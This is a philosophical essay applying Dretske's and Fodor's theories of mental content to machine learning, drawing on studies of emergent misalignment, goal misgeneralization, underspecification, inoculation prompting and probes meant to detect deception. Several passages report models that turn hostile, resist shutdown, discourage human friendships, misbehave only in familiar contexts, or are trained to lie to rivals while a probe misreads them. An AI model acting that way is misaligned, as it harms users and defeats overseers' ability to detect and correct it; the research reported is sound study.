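Still, suppose the model has the grid right and then continues a list with a word that isn't a neighbor. This looks like a mistake, but pretraining alone doesn't seem to explain why, since nothing in it made "apple" a neighbor of "bird". One option is to treat the prompt as a short learning period, which perhaps ends when the activations suddenly rearrange. Another is to say that pretraining gave the model's states the function of fitting whatever pattern the current text has, and the prompt supplies the pattern. The second option seems better, because it explains why a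 pattern in the prompt should matter to the model and lets learning have a single end. But it makes the content of a state depend on the prompt as well as on the training.

Fine-tuning can also change when a state occurs. Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the answers didn't mention. On a set of questions unrelated to code, the new model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, and the original gave none. Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared activations before and after this kind of training and found a pattern that in ordinary text tends to occur with quotations from morally dubious characters. Fine-tuning made this pattern more active, and strengthening or weakening it made the bad behavior more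 or less common. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored the original behavior.

Fine-tuning seems to have made an existing state active in new situations. If pretraining alone fixed the state's content, it still represents a dubious character speaking, and it misrepresents the situation when someone asks for advice about dinner. If fine-tuning also helps fix the content, that content may have broadened to cover such requests. The first description seems more natural, partly because so few examples undid the change. But the state may be less like a belief about who is speaking than like a setting that controls how the model speaks, in which case it would be neither true nor false under either description.

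Dretske's 1986 argument suggests that some later training could make a state's content clearer. Suppose developers train an image model on daylight photographs, then on infrared pictures and then on recordings of barking, and the same "dog" state comes to respond to all three. The state has then occurred with dogs at every stage, but not with any single pattern of light or sound. The argument requires the state to be the same at each stage, which the developers would have to check. It also has the weakness Slater found in Nora's case, since a model that learns from recordings may learn to respond to the hiss of a particular microphone as easily as to a bark.

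## Cases the learner never met, and the part of the teacher

Fodor called the learning period "ingenious but hopeless", and his main reason doesn't depend on when learning ends. Suppose a boy named Sam has 100 lessons, in which his teacher shows him 40 dogs, 30 cats and 30 rabbits, always up close and in good light. His "dog" state occurs for every dog and for nothing else. On the way home after the last lesson, Sam sees a fox at dusk, and the state occurs.

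On Dretske's 1981 account the state means "dog", so Sam is wrong about the fox. Fodor argued that the same account makes Sam right:

1. During the lessons, only dogs caused the state.
2. After the lessons, a fox at dusk caused it.
3. If a fox at dusk had turned up during the lessons, it would have caused the state then too.
4. What a state carries information about depends on what would cause it, and not just on what happened to cause it.
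5. So the lessons linked the state to "dog or fox at dusk".
6. So the state has that content, and it was correct on the way home.

The fox is an *unmet case*, a kind of thing that never occurred in learning but would trigger the state. The first two steps of the argument only describe the story, and the conclusion follows if the remaining steps are true. So Dretske has to deny either that a fox would have triggered the state during the lessons or that this matters. In *Misinformation*, Godfrey-Smith (1989) called Fodor's paper the classic presentation of the problem of error, which he considered the most persistent problem for informational theories.

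### Would the fox have triggered the state earlier?

Fodor more or less stipulated that the fox would have caused the same response during the learning period. This is fair for the story as told. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Sam meets the fox immediately after graduating, and we imagine the same fox appearing just before, so Sam's brain could hardly have changed much in between.

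But some later mistakes depend on later changes. Suppose Sam's eyesight fails when he is sixty, and he takes a fox for a dog in broad daylight. He would not have done that at ten, so Fodor's argument doesn't apply, and Dretske can say that Sam is wrong. Oddly, on Dretske's account, Sam can then misrepresent a fox fifty years after his lessons but not on the walk home from them.

A better reply to Fodor is that a fox at dusk could not have appeared in these lessons, because the teacher held them in good light. Dretske had stressed the care that goes into giving the learner a clear signal, and he already measures information against conditions that we treat as fixed. If good light is one of those conditions, Fodor's hypothetical lesson violates it, and a fox in good light would not have triggered the state.

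Fodor answers this while discussing normal conditions in general. The diameter of a coin in your pocket depends on both the air temperature and your body temperature. If we hold your body temperature fixed, its diameter indicates the air temperature, and if we hold the air temperature fixed, it indicates your body temperature. Nothing about the coin makes one of these the thing it represents and the other a background condition. A voltmeter is different, because a reading of zero represents that there is no voltage, not that either there is no voltage or the terminals are corroded. But we know this because somebody built it to measure voltage. So Dretske needs a reason other than the teacher's intentions to treat the light as a condition and the dog as what the state represents. Fodor did think that nature might supply purposes that nobody intended.

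The reply also covers only mistakes that come from a poor view. Suppose Sam meets a coyote at noon, ten feet away, and his state occurs because he has never seen a coyote. Better light would not prevent this mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that someone who confuses foxes with dogs even in normal conditions may only have a representation of the dog family. That is believable for a beginner, but it implies that people who clearly see a new kind of thing can't be wrong about it through ignorance. Buckner's daughter, for example, would have been right when she called a tiger a big kitty.

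### Do things that never happened count?

Dretske could instead say that only the 40 real dogs count, and that it doesn't matter how the learner would have responded to a coyote. But on his own theory, information requires a lawful connection, and a connection that held only because no coyote happened to come by looks like the sort of coincidence he wanted to exclude.

Fodor also pointed out that Dretske himself counted a case the learner never met as part of what a concept means. The example is a planet with two liquids, H2O and a lookalike that philosophers call XYZ, where a person learns the concept of water only from samples of XYZ. Dretske held that when this person believes that something is water, the belief is that it is either H2O or XYZ. H2O is included, although the person never met it while learning, because it would have produced the same response.

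Dretske's views on knowledge suggest the same conclusion. In his précis, you can't know that Jimmy has come home by seeing him walk through the door if it could have been his twin brother Johnny. Even if Johnny rarely comes home so early, you still can't know as long as his doing so is a relevant possibility. Suppose that coyotes live in the hills behind Sam's school. If the animals had wandered in by themselves, perhaps 5 coyotes would have come in along with the 40 dogs, and all 45 animals would have triggered the state. The probability that an animal was a dog, given the state, would have been 40/45, or about 0.89.

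In the actual lessons the probability was 1, partly because Sam's state separated dogs from cats and rabbits, and partly because the teacher kept out coyotes, which it could not have separated from dogs. If her choice of animals is allowed to raise the probability to 1, the state gets its content partly from an ability that Sam doesn't have. Lecture notes from the University of Houston make a similar point about mice and shrews. On a theory of this kind, the content depends on what the state is disposed to respond to, not on what happens to come up in the lessons, so the learner's state meant "mouse or shrew" all along.

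### Dretske's own test

Dretske ruled out "oxygen" as the content of a child's "water" state by asking how the child would respond to new samples, such as rust.

Dretske treats the response to a new sample differently in the passage just before this, about the child who calls an airplane a bird. Neither the airplane nor the rust was in the lessons. If the child had called rust "water", Dretske would presumably have concluded that the child had learned something broader than "water". But when the child calls an airplane "bird", he concludes that the child has a concept of birds and has misapplied it. By the test he used for water, the child's concept would cover both birds and airplanes, because the properties that caused the response are ones they share.

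Dretske could say that a single slip doesn't count as a test result. If the child confuses airplanes with birds only when they are tiny specks, and never at an airport, the state is still sensitive to being a bird and the speck was just a poor signal. A child who called a parked airplane a bird would fail the test. This would make the two passages consistent, and it is probably the best reading of Dretske, but it brings back the reply about good light, along with its limits.

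It also doesn't help that a child's concept may at first only approximate the adult one, because an airplane may fit the approximate concept. The child's thought would then be true, even though the concept is immature.

### A different what-if

Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, think that Dretske and Stampe anticipated the disjunction problem and that Fodor's objection doesn't undermine their theories. They say this in a note that cites a 1996 paper by Gibson, and don't argue for it there.

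One way out is to ask what would have stopped the state from getting its role, instead of asking, as Fodor does, what would have triggered it. Slater raises a similar question about bacteria that steer by tiny magnets. If the surrounding magnetic field had not reliably pointed toward oxygen-free water, there is no reason to think the mechanism would have evolved. So the connection with oxygen-free water helps explain why the bacteria have the magnets, but a biologist's use of a bar magnet to steer them does not.

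This gives a sensible result for Sam, who would not have acquired the state without dogs in the lessons. There were no coyotes in the lessons and Sam acquired it anyway, so coyotes don't explain why, even though they would trigger the state. Dretske's 1988 account works in much the same way, because only things that actually happened can reinforce a link.

Dretske preferred the more modest description, that the magnets only indicate the direction of the field. A critic could similarly say that Sam's state did its job in the lessons by responding to a certain outline, which every dog had. Coyotes have that outline too. So the new question rules out things that were absent from the lessons, but it doesn't settle which of two properties matters when both were always present together.

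### The teacher would have corrected him

Fodor offered Dretske another reply. If a fox had triggered the state during a lesson, the teacher would have told Sam he was wrong, but she would never have corrected him about a dog. So the counterfactuals do distinguish dogs from foxes, provided we include what the teacher would have done.

Fodor thought neither of them could accept this. Dretske's principle was that a state's content depends on how it correlates with the world, but in the reply it depends on the teacher's intention to reward Sam only for dogs. The reply also breaks the naturalistic constraint, because an intention to reward responses to dogs already has content. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that the learning story may have relied on the teacher's intentions from the beginning.

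If we describe the teacher without mentioning her intentions, we seem to get the wrong result when she is fooled too. On this description, she nods at some animals and frowns at others, and which animals would make her frown is a natural fact. Suppose Sam sees 20 foxes at dusk, 3 of them trigger his state, and his teacher would have taken one of those 3 for a dog. She would have frowned at two and nodded at one, so Sam would count as wrong about two foxes and right about the third. But it seems obvious that the third fox would have fooled them both.

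We can say that it would have fooled them both only if we also say that the teacher's own state means "dog". She may have learned this from another teacher, but then we have to ask why that teacher's state means "dog", and somebody must have learned without a teacher.

Perhaps the world, rather than a teacher, can correct the learner. Roche and Sober show how this might work with two kinds of frog that meet flies and BB pellets. The safe frog has a single belief, "fly or pellet", which is never wrong, and it eats whatever causes that belief. The risky frog has one belief for flies and another for pellets, and it sometimes confuses them. Suppose that eating a fly gives 1 unit of benefit and eating a pellet does 2 units of harm, and that out of 100 objects 20 are flies, 30 are pellets and the rest are neither. The risky frog mistakes one fly in ten for a pellet and one pellet in ten for a fly.

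| | Flies eaten | Pellets eaten | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe frog | 20 | 30 | 20 − 60 = −40 |
| Risky frog | 18 | 3 | 18 − 6 = 12 |

The risky frog does much better even though it is the only one with false beliefs. In general, it does better whenever the pellets it avoids would have harmed it more than the flies it misses would have helped it. Natural selection can therefore favor animals that make mistakes, and no teacher has to intend anything. However, Roche and Sober start by assuming that the frogs have beliefs with these contents, and ask which frogs would do better. Their result explains why an animal might come to draw finer distinctions even if this leads to some errors, but it doesn't explain what makes a state mean "fly".

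The consequences of a mistake also limit how precise the correction can be. Sam's state would come to exclude foxes if mistaking them for dogs had bad consequences for him. If foxes were harmless and as friendly as dogs, nothing would correct him.

Dretske's 1986 argument doesn't involve a teacher, but Slater thinks it requires a *Perfect Learner*. This learner resembles a pupil whose teacher never makes a mistake. She adds that in the ordinary psychological sense, a person can learn that men are dangerous even if they aren't. If Dretske replied that animals learn what was true in their experience, meaning how they represent the world to themselves, he would be using representation to explain representation. Relying on the teacher's intentions is the same mistake.

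Human learners complicate matters further because they think about why they are seeing particular examples. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people generalize more strongly from examples they think a helpful teacher chose than from examples they think came up at random. This makes sense if the teacher picks examples from the things a word covers. Suppose a word could mean either "dog" or "dog or fox", half of all dogs and foxes are dogs, and the teacher gives ten examples. If the word means "dog", all ten are certain to be dogs. If it means "dog or fox" and the teacher picks at random from what it covers, the probability of ten dogs is 1 in 1,024. Seeing ten dogs and no foxes is therefore good evidence that the word doesn't cover foxes.

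A child who trusts the teacher may not need correction to exclude a case they have never met. This might well be how children learn words from a handful of examples. But the child must already be able to think about what somebody is trying to teach, so this can't explain how the child first came to have thoughts with content.

### Is the loss a teacher without intentions?

A teacher's job has two parts, selecting examples and correcting the learner. In a model's training, somebody selects the examples, and the loss, which is arithmetic and has no intentions, determines how the model is corrected.

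The usual loss for a labeled photograph is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that label. Suppose a model sees a fox and gives "dog" a probability of 0.95 and "fox" a probability of 0.02. If the label is "fox", the loss is about 3.9. If the label is "dog", it is about 0.05. The photograph and the output are the same in both cases, so only the label determines whether the model needs much correction.

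People usually write the labels and intend them to be true. Fodor objected to theories in which intentions are essential, but they may not be essential here. If the same photographs and labels had ended up in the same file by accident, training would have produced the same parameters. So for the examples in the file, we can treat a label as a mark that the loss uses, without asking what anyone meant by it.

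That doesn't help with the unmet case, because a fox that wasn't in the file has no label. To claim that training would have corrected the model about foxes, we have to say what label a fox would have received, and the loss doesn't determine that. Suppose the labelers could choose only "dog", "cat" or "rabbit". Some might have called the fox a dog, and others might have thrown the picture away. What would have happened depends on their instructions, their habits and whether they could recognize a fox. We face the same choice as with Sam's teacher, who either has intentions or makes mistakes that don't count as mistakes.

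Next-word prediction looks more promising, because the text supplies the answer and nobody has to judge the model's output. People wrote the text on purpose, but usually not to teach a model. If such a model has a teacher, it has about as few intentions as a teacher could have.

But the text corrects a model's predictions of words, not its judgments about animals. Suppose 100 passages read "Something with a bushy tail slipped into the hedge. It was a", and the next word is "fox" in 70, "cat" in 20 and "dog" in 10. Suppose also that the animal was always a fox, so 30 of the writers were wrong. A model that gives the three words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has an average loss of about 0.80. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has an average loss of about 1.40. Training would push the second model toward the first, even though the second was closer to the truth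 about the animals.

The unmet case is also harder to specify for a language model. If no text in the training data mentioned foxes, we would have to imagine some that did, and the correction would depend on what we imagined. A biology textbook and a fable would correct the model in different directions. Labels at least let us correct a model about foxes, but they bring back the question of who decides what a fox should count as. Training on plain text avoids that question mostly because it corrects something other than how the model classifies foxes.

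### Running the what-if as an experiment

Developers can train a model again on different data, whereas we can't repeat Sam's childhood with a fox in it. They also often keep *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model's parameters from various points in training. With retraining and checkpoints, we can test two claims that are easy to confuse in Fodor's argument.

One reading is that the fox would have triggered the state during training. To test this, we can load the last checkpoint before training ended and show it a fox. This takes no retraining and is close to what Fodor meant, since he was asking about the learner's sensitivity during learning. We could also try earlier checkpoints. If the model began to respond to foxes only after later fine-tuning, it resembles Sam at sixty, and Fodor's argument doesn't apply.

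The other claim is that training would have corrected the response. To test this, we add foxes to the training data, train again and compare. Suppose we test each version of the model on 100 new photographs of foxes, with these results:

| Training data | Foxes that trigger the "dog" state |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 60 |
| Original, plus 200 more dogs | 58 |
| Original, plus 200 foxes labeled "fox" | 4 |
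| Original, plus 200 foxes labeled "dog" | 97 |

The extra dogs are a control for the effect of simply adding photographs. These made-up results would show that the original model was sensitive to foxes and that training could have removed the sensitivity. But training could also have strengthened it, and the experiment can't tell us which of the last two rows matters for the original model. If we choose the row with correct labels because foxes aren't dogs, we have assumed that the state was supposed to mean "dog".

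Developers could avoid choosing a label by using training that doesn't need one, such as having the model fill in missing parts of pictures. If they added pictures of foxes and the model came to represent foxes differently from dogs, the difference would come from the pictures and the task. This would be fairly close to Buckner's view that a state means whatever learning from errors would make it better at indicating. The answer may still depend on how many fox pictures they added. Five might change nothing, while 50,000 might lead the model to distinguish foxes of different ages.

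In practice, a retrained model may also have no state that corresponds exactly to the one in the old model, because training starts from random parameters and small differences in the data can add up. Starting both versions from the same parameters and showing them the examples in the same order would help. Developers could also continue training from a checkpoint and follow the state as it changes.

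The studies of models fine-tuned on insecure code come close to this second method, but the researchers were not testing Fodor's argument and were studying how the new examples affected the model's behavior on other subjects. A direct test would add examples of what the model had been getting wrong, and would need a version with each plausible label.

Researchers can also estimate an example's effect without retraining, a practice they call *data attribution*. One method computes the direction in which a photograph would push the parameters, adjusts for how sharply the loss rises around their current values, and predicts how the model's output would change. In principle this works for a photograph that was never in the training data, so we could estimate the effect that one labeled photograph of a fox would have had. But the estimate is reliable only for small changes, and it requires a label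 for the fox, as retraining does.

Even a clear result wouldn't settle what gives a state its content, which Roche and Sober distinguish from what counts as evidence about that content. Suppose a model stopped responding to foxes as soon as it trained on a few of them, whatever the task. This might be good evidence that its state had meant "dog" all along, but it would be strange if the state had that meaning *because* of an experiment nobody had run yet.

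Roche and Sober suggest using a statistical idea to weigh the evidence. The hypothesis that the state means "dog" and sometimes occurs by mistake is simple, but it counts a few cases as errors. A hypothesis that counts none as errors has to keep adding exceptions, such as foxes at dusk and a coyote behind a fence. The second fits the past record better but may be fitting accidents, which statisticians call *overfitting*. One standard remedy, the Akaike Information Criterion, penalizes a hypothesis for each adjustable part. Roche and Sober argue that the hypothesis that allows errors should often predict new cases better. A researcher could test this on the model's responses to animals that weren't used to form either hypothesis, without first deciding how anyone ought to label a fox.

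## Experiments with training data that fit more than one rule

Sam's lessons left out foxes, but lessons can also go wrong without leaving out any kind of animal. Suppose all 40 of his dogs wore collars, and none of the 30 cats or 30 rabbits did. Being a dog and wearing a collar are then *confounded properties*, meaning that Sam never saw one without the other. At least four rules for when his "dog" state occurs fit every lesson, and they give different results only for animals he hasn't met.

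| Rule | Dog with a collar (met) | Cat without a collar (met) | Cat with a collar (not met) | Dog without a collar (not met) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | yes | no | no | yes |
| "collar" | yes | no | yes | no |
| "dog with a collar" | yes | no | no | no |
| "dog or collar" | yes | no | yes | yes |

The record of what caused the state doesn't favor "dog" over "collar". Whenever the state occurred, both a dog and a collar were present, so each has a probability of 1, given the state. Dretske's requirement of digital form points to the narrowest rule, "dog with a collar", which few people would accept as what Sam had in mind. As with water and oxygen, we could show Sam one without the other, such as a dog without a collar. His response would tell us which property he had become sensitive to, but the lessons couldn't explain why it was that one. The explanation would have to lie in Sam himself,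 who may have been born finding faces more interesting than collars, or may have learned elsewhere that collars come off.

In machine learning, a learner's *inductive bias* is its tendency to settle on some rules over others that fit the training data equally well. Researchers can study it directly by deliberately training a model on data in which two properties always occur together, then testing it on cases where they occur separately.

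### A coin at the end of every level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, so the training data fit both "get the coin" and "get to the end". When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

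This would not be clear from the success rate alone. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because a player crossing the level often hits the coin by accident. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding lava and monsters.

Langosco and colleagues also found that "get to the end" was still too vague a description. Their agents had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward to expect from each position. The critic's estimate was highest beside the end wall, and the coin had no noticeable effect on it. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the actor's rule had been to reach the wall, the agent should have stopped there, but in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall, it went through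 and kept moving right. So the actor followed something like "move right", while the critic gave its highest estimates at the wall. Both had learned from the same levels, which is good evidence that the levels didn't determine either rule.

In another experiment, the agent had to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The test mazes contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, so the agent had to go by either shape or color. It usually went to the gem (89% of 102 trials, leaving out those where the red line was in the way). Nothing in training made color a better guide than shape, so any reason the agent had to prefer color came from the network or the training method.

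This preference can outweigh some contrary evidence. In a third set of mazes, the reward was a piece of cheese, at first always in the top right corner. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner, so that it was no longer always in the corner itself. The agents kept navigating by location until the region was quite large. On Dretske's 1981 account, a state that occurred in response to even one piece of cheese outside the corner during training could not have meant "corner".

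CoinRun agents needed much less correction. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more random placement helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in it. A few examples that separate the properties can therefore affect what an agent learns more than thousands that don't. On Buckner's view, content depends on where further learning would lead. Further learning would have led these agents to the coin, even though their original training didn't favor it, but only because the researchers kept the reward attached to the coin.

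Dretske's 1988 account has the same problem here as it had with Nora's friendly dogs. Reward strengthened whatever led the agent to the end of the level, and reaching the end and getting the coin explained why that worked equally well. The evidence is limited because the networks were fairly small, the games were simple, and the researchers inferred the agents' goals from their routes.

### Models that differ only by chance

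If a learner's built-in preferences settled every choice that the data left open, two models with the same design and the same data should end up with the same rule. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, on the same photographs. The copies differed only in the *random seed*, a number that determines the random choices made in training, such as the network's starting parameters.

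The copies were almost equally accurate on *held-out data*, photographs from the same source as the training data that the developers kept back for testing. The researchers then gave them stress tests, using photographs that deliberately differed from the training data. One of these tests, ObjectNet, uses photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test photographs | Average accuracy of the 50 models | Standard deviation |
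|---|---|---|
| Held-out | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Heavily brightened | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The models' results varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones, and their results on the held-out photographs were of little use for predicting their results on the pixelated ones. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data.

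Pairs of models disagreed about 50.9% of the photographs in the ObjectNet stress test, against 24.5% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Some of that increase comes from the models making more mistakes on ObjectNet, since mistakes tend to be scattered. But D'Amour and colleagues compared the models' ObjectNet scores with what they would expect if the mistakes had fallen on the models at random. The real scores varied more than that (p = 0.002), so some models were systematically better than others.

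The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues has only two unknown numbers. In a standard model of an epidemic, each infected person infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days. While almost everyone can still catch the disease, the number of infections grows at a rate of β − 1/D per day. This rate is 0.2 if β is 0.4 and D is 5, and also if β is 0.3 and D is 10, so no amount of early data can separate the two versions. But at the peak, the first version has about 15% of the population infected at once and the second about 30%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted a model like this to early data, the result depended on the starting value of D.

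The language models in their study are closer to the case of Sam and the collars. They trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are, varying the random seeds in pretraining and fine-tuning. All the versions did this about equally well. They then checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these judgments and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some versions relied on gender much more than others.

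These results are a problem for the idea that the training distribution fixes content by itself. Two of the 50 image models may sort pixelated pictures differently even though they learned from the same photographs. Either their states have the same contents and one model makes more mistakes, or the contents differ because of something other than the photographs. Built-in preferences can't be the whole explanation either, because the models had the same design. The design seems to have limited which rules a model could learn, and chance seems to have determined which of those it did learn. D'Amour and colleagues got all this evidence from the models' answers, without needing to look at their activations.

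### Narrow lessons with broad results

The agents in CoinRun were trained from scratch. Most fine-tuning starts with a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text, so its preferences come partly from that text.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on outdated names for birds. The model then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century, according to *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026). Old names for birds mostly occur in old books, so the examples fit both the narrow rule "use the old names for birds" and the broad rule "answer as someone from the 19th century would". The two rules give different answers to a question such as "What year is it?", but the training data covered only birds. A person given the same examples would probably adopt the narrow rule, and might ask what the examples were for.

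Ye and colleagues built a program to find many more cases like this. It searches for small sets of ordinary-looking questions and answers, about 150 pairs each, that have an unexpected effect on a model trained on them. It found 6,575 sets, which together produced eight kinds of behavior, such as resisting being shut down. Ye and colleagues then showed machine-learning researchers examples from 64 of the sets and asked them to predict the effect. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time on the same sets.

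The program searched for effects that are hard to predict, so the study doesn't show that most training data has them. It does show that someone can read the examples carefully and still not know which rule a model will learn from them. Many of the sets also affected models of other sizes and from other developers, although the search had used only one small model. The differences among the 50 image models, by contrast, came down to chance. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) also found a regular pattern. When five models were fine-tuned to be unsafe or to flatter the user on one topic, the rate of the behavior on that topic predicted its rate on other topics, and nearly the same line fit every model. Predictions for a model left out of the calculation were fairly accurate for unsafe behavior (median R² of 0.67) and very accurate for flattery (0.94).

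Models that have read similar text may therefore share preferences about which rule to adopt. The direct way to test this is to change what a model reads first and keep the later training the same, as Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, did:

1. They wrote 1,000 documents about an invented character called Ducky, who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. They mixed these with ordinary web pages and trained a model to predict the text.
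2. They fine-tuned the model on 1,000 questions and answers that explain science like a rubber duck. None of these answers tried to put anyone off their friends.
3. They asked the model questions about friendship.
4. They repeated the second and third steps with a model that had never seen the documents.

The model that had read about Ducky began urging people to let their friendships lapse, while the other model did not. Hahm and colleagues also invented a character who likes owls and acacia trees, and another who is interested in quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity. Across the three characters and two models, the behavior that the fine-tuning left out appeared in 23% to 93% of answers. It appeared in no answers after the documents alone or the fine-tuning alone.

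The researchers tested whether the documents had made the models generally odd, so that any later fine-tuning would bring the oddness out. They fine-tuned one of the models on behaviors that weren't in the documents, such as a preference for cats instead of owls. The unwanted behavior then appeared in at most 10% of answers, compared with at least 49% when the fine-tuning matched the character. When the researchers told the model to behave like the character in one respect, instead of fine-tuning it this way, it showed the other behavior in about half of its answers.

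The result holds even if no document mentions both behaviors. In one version, some documents paired Ducky's rubber-duck style with discouraging friendships, and others described a different character who discouraged friendships and recommended whisky. Fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style alone then led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of its answers.

This is the clearest evidence in these studies about what determines which rule a model learns. The fine-tuning examples were the same for both models, and they fit "explain science like a rubber duck" as well as "be like Ducky". Only the earlier documents made the second rule available. So if we count only the fine-tuning as learning, two models that behave very differently have the same learning history. If we count the earlier documents too, the training data do explain the difference, but not in the way Dretske had in mind, since the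 whisky never occurred with the rubber duck. The study is limited because the characters are invented, another language model judged the answers, and each rate is based on 100 responses to ten questions.

### The same answers under a different instruction

Developers can also change what a model learns from answers by changing the requests that come before them. In the insecure-code study, nobody had asked for flawed code, so the examples fit both the rule "write insecure code" and the rule "harm the people you are talking to". *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on insecure code with an educational purpose did not become broadly harmful. Giving flawed code to someone who requests it to teach a class is helpful, so the second rule no longer fits the examples.

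Two research groups have turned this into a method. They add an instruction asking for the unwanted behavior to the training examples, and leave it out when people use the model. According to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the model then shows the behavior less often than if it had been trained on the same answers without the instruction. The paper proposes that the instruction already gets the model to do most of what the examples show, so training changes the model's general behavior less.

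A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) sketches the mathematics. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model flatters people in 5% of its answers and that all the answers in the training data are flattering. Without any instruction, training has to raise the rate by 95 points. If an instruction to flatter people already raises the rate to 90%, training with that instruction has to add only 10 points. The model will then flatter people in 15% of its answers in ordinary use if all of that change carries over, or 10% if half of it does.

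The first group found that an instruction has this effect only if its meaning fits the behavior, so the model must connect the instruction's words with the behavior before the training starts. That connection comes from earlier training, as it did with Ducky. However, when the researchers used the method to stop a model from learning to answer in Spanish, it also changed how much the model learned to write in capital letters, and they don't know why. They tested the method only with fine-tuning on example answers, not with reinforcement learning.

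The two training distributions are different even though the answers are identical, because the instruction is part of what the model received. These studies show that what a model learns depends on the context in which the answers appeared, as well as on the answers themselves. This supports the view that the training distribution fixes content, because a difference in the data led to the different results. However, the instruction's effect depended on what the model already took it to mean, which is a difficulty for that view.

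Training meant to undo a habit can also fit more than one rule. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. The model then did well on the standard questions, but it still occasionally gave harmful answers when a prompt resembled the insecure-code examples. The harmless examples apparently fit both "never behave badly" and "behave badly only when the conversation looks like that code". Performance on standard questions can't distinguish between these rules, which makes the earlier finding that a few hundred harmless examples restored a model's original behavior a little less reassuring.

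### What the activations add

The evidence so far comes from how models behave. An internal state can have one content while the model's behavior suggests another, so we also need evidence about the states themselves.

There is some evidence that a model fine-tuned on narrow data can adopt a broader rule that also fits the data. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) summarizes an analysis of one of the models that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on harmless-looking narrow data. The analysis used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many parts, each active for only a few kinds of input. Fine-tuning had mainly strengthened parts related to a general kind of character, rather than parts specific to the task, and these also became active on unrelated inputs. That is what we would expect if the model had adopted the broad rule.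 *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports a proposal that models learn the broad solution because it gives a lower loss than the narrow one, is more stable, and has more effect on the model's output on the text it first learned from.

Earlier training can also change how far a later lesson spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers first trained a model to take on a character, such as a goblin, in its default behavior. They then fine-tuned it on examples that began with a particular text. The effects spread to prompts with other openings more than they would have without the first stage. The activations linked with the different openings had also moved closer to the model's default activations.

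Researchers who want to know what a state represents often use a probe, like the one that read the board positions from Othello-GPT. But a probe also learns from training data, which can contain confounds. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how badly such confounds can mislead probes meant to detect whether a model is being deceptive.

In Jayabahu's game, the model's instructions contain a secret number, 0 or 1, and someone asks for it. The model should give the true number to an ally and the other number to a rival. One model, Gemma-2-9B, learned through reinforcement learning to lie to rivals every time. Jayabahu then trained a probe to read the true number from the model's activations, using only conversations with allies. In those conversations, the true number is always the same as the answer the model was supposed to give, so the two are confounded in the probe's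 training data.

A probe's score is the chance that it gives a higher value to a randomly chosen conversation where the number is 1 than to one where it is 0. A probe that guesses scores 0.5, and one that always ranks them the wrong way round scores 0. On new conversations with rivals, the probe scored 0.006. With a rival, the answer the model should give is always the opposite of the true number, so the same probe must score 0.994 as a detector of that answer. A second probe, trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, scored 1.000 for the true number on the same activations. Someone who relied only on the first probe could therefore mistake its low score for a sign that the model had stopped representing the truth or was hiding it.

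A probe doesn't always pick up the answer in cases like this. Jayabahu trained two versions of another model, Llama-3.1-8B, that differed only in two training settings. A probe trained on conversations with allies scored 0.056 on one version and 0.815 on the other. The second version hadn't learned to lie properly and gave rivals the same answer whatever the number was. In a further test, two probes were both perfect on new conversations with allies, but one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals. Which property a probe detected therefore depended on the state of the model and on the conversations used to train the probe, and perfect scores on familiar cases didn't show which property it was.

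Jayabahu's evidence has three main weaknesses. The second probe had about twice as many examples, which might explain part of its advantage. The secret number appears in the prompt, so the probes may have been detecting a copy of the text rather than anything like a belief. The study also tests what a probe can detect, not what the model uses to choose its answer.

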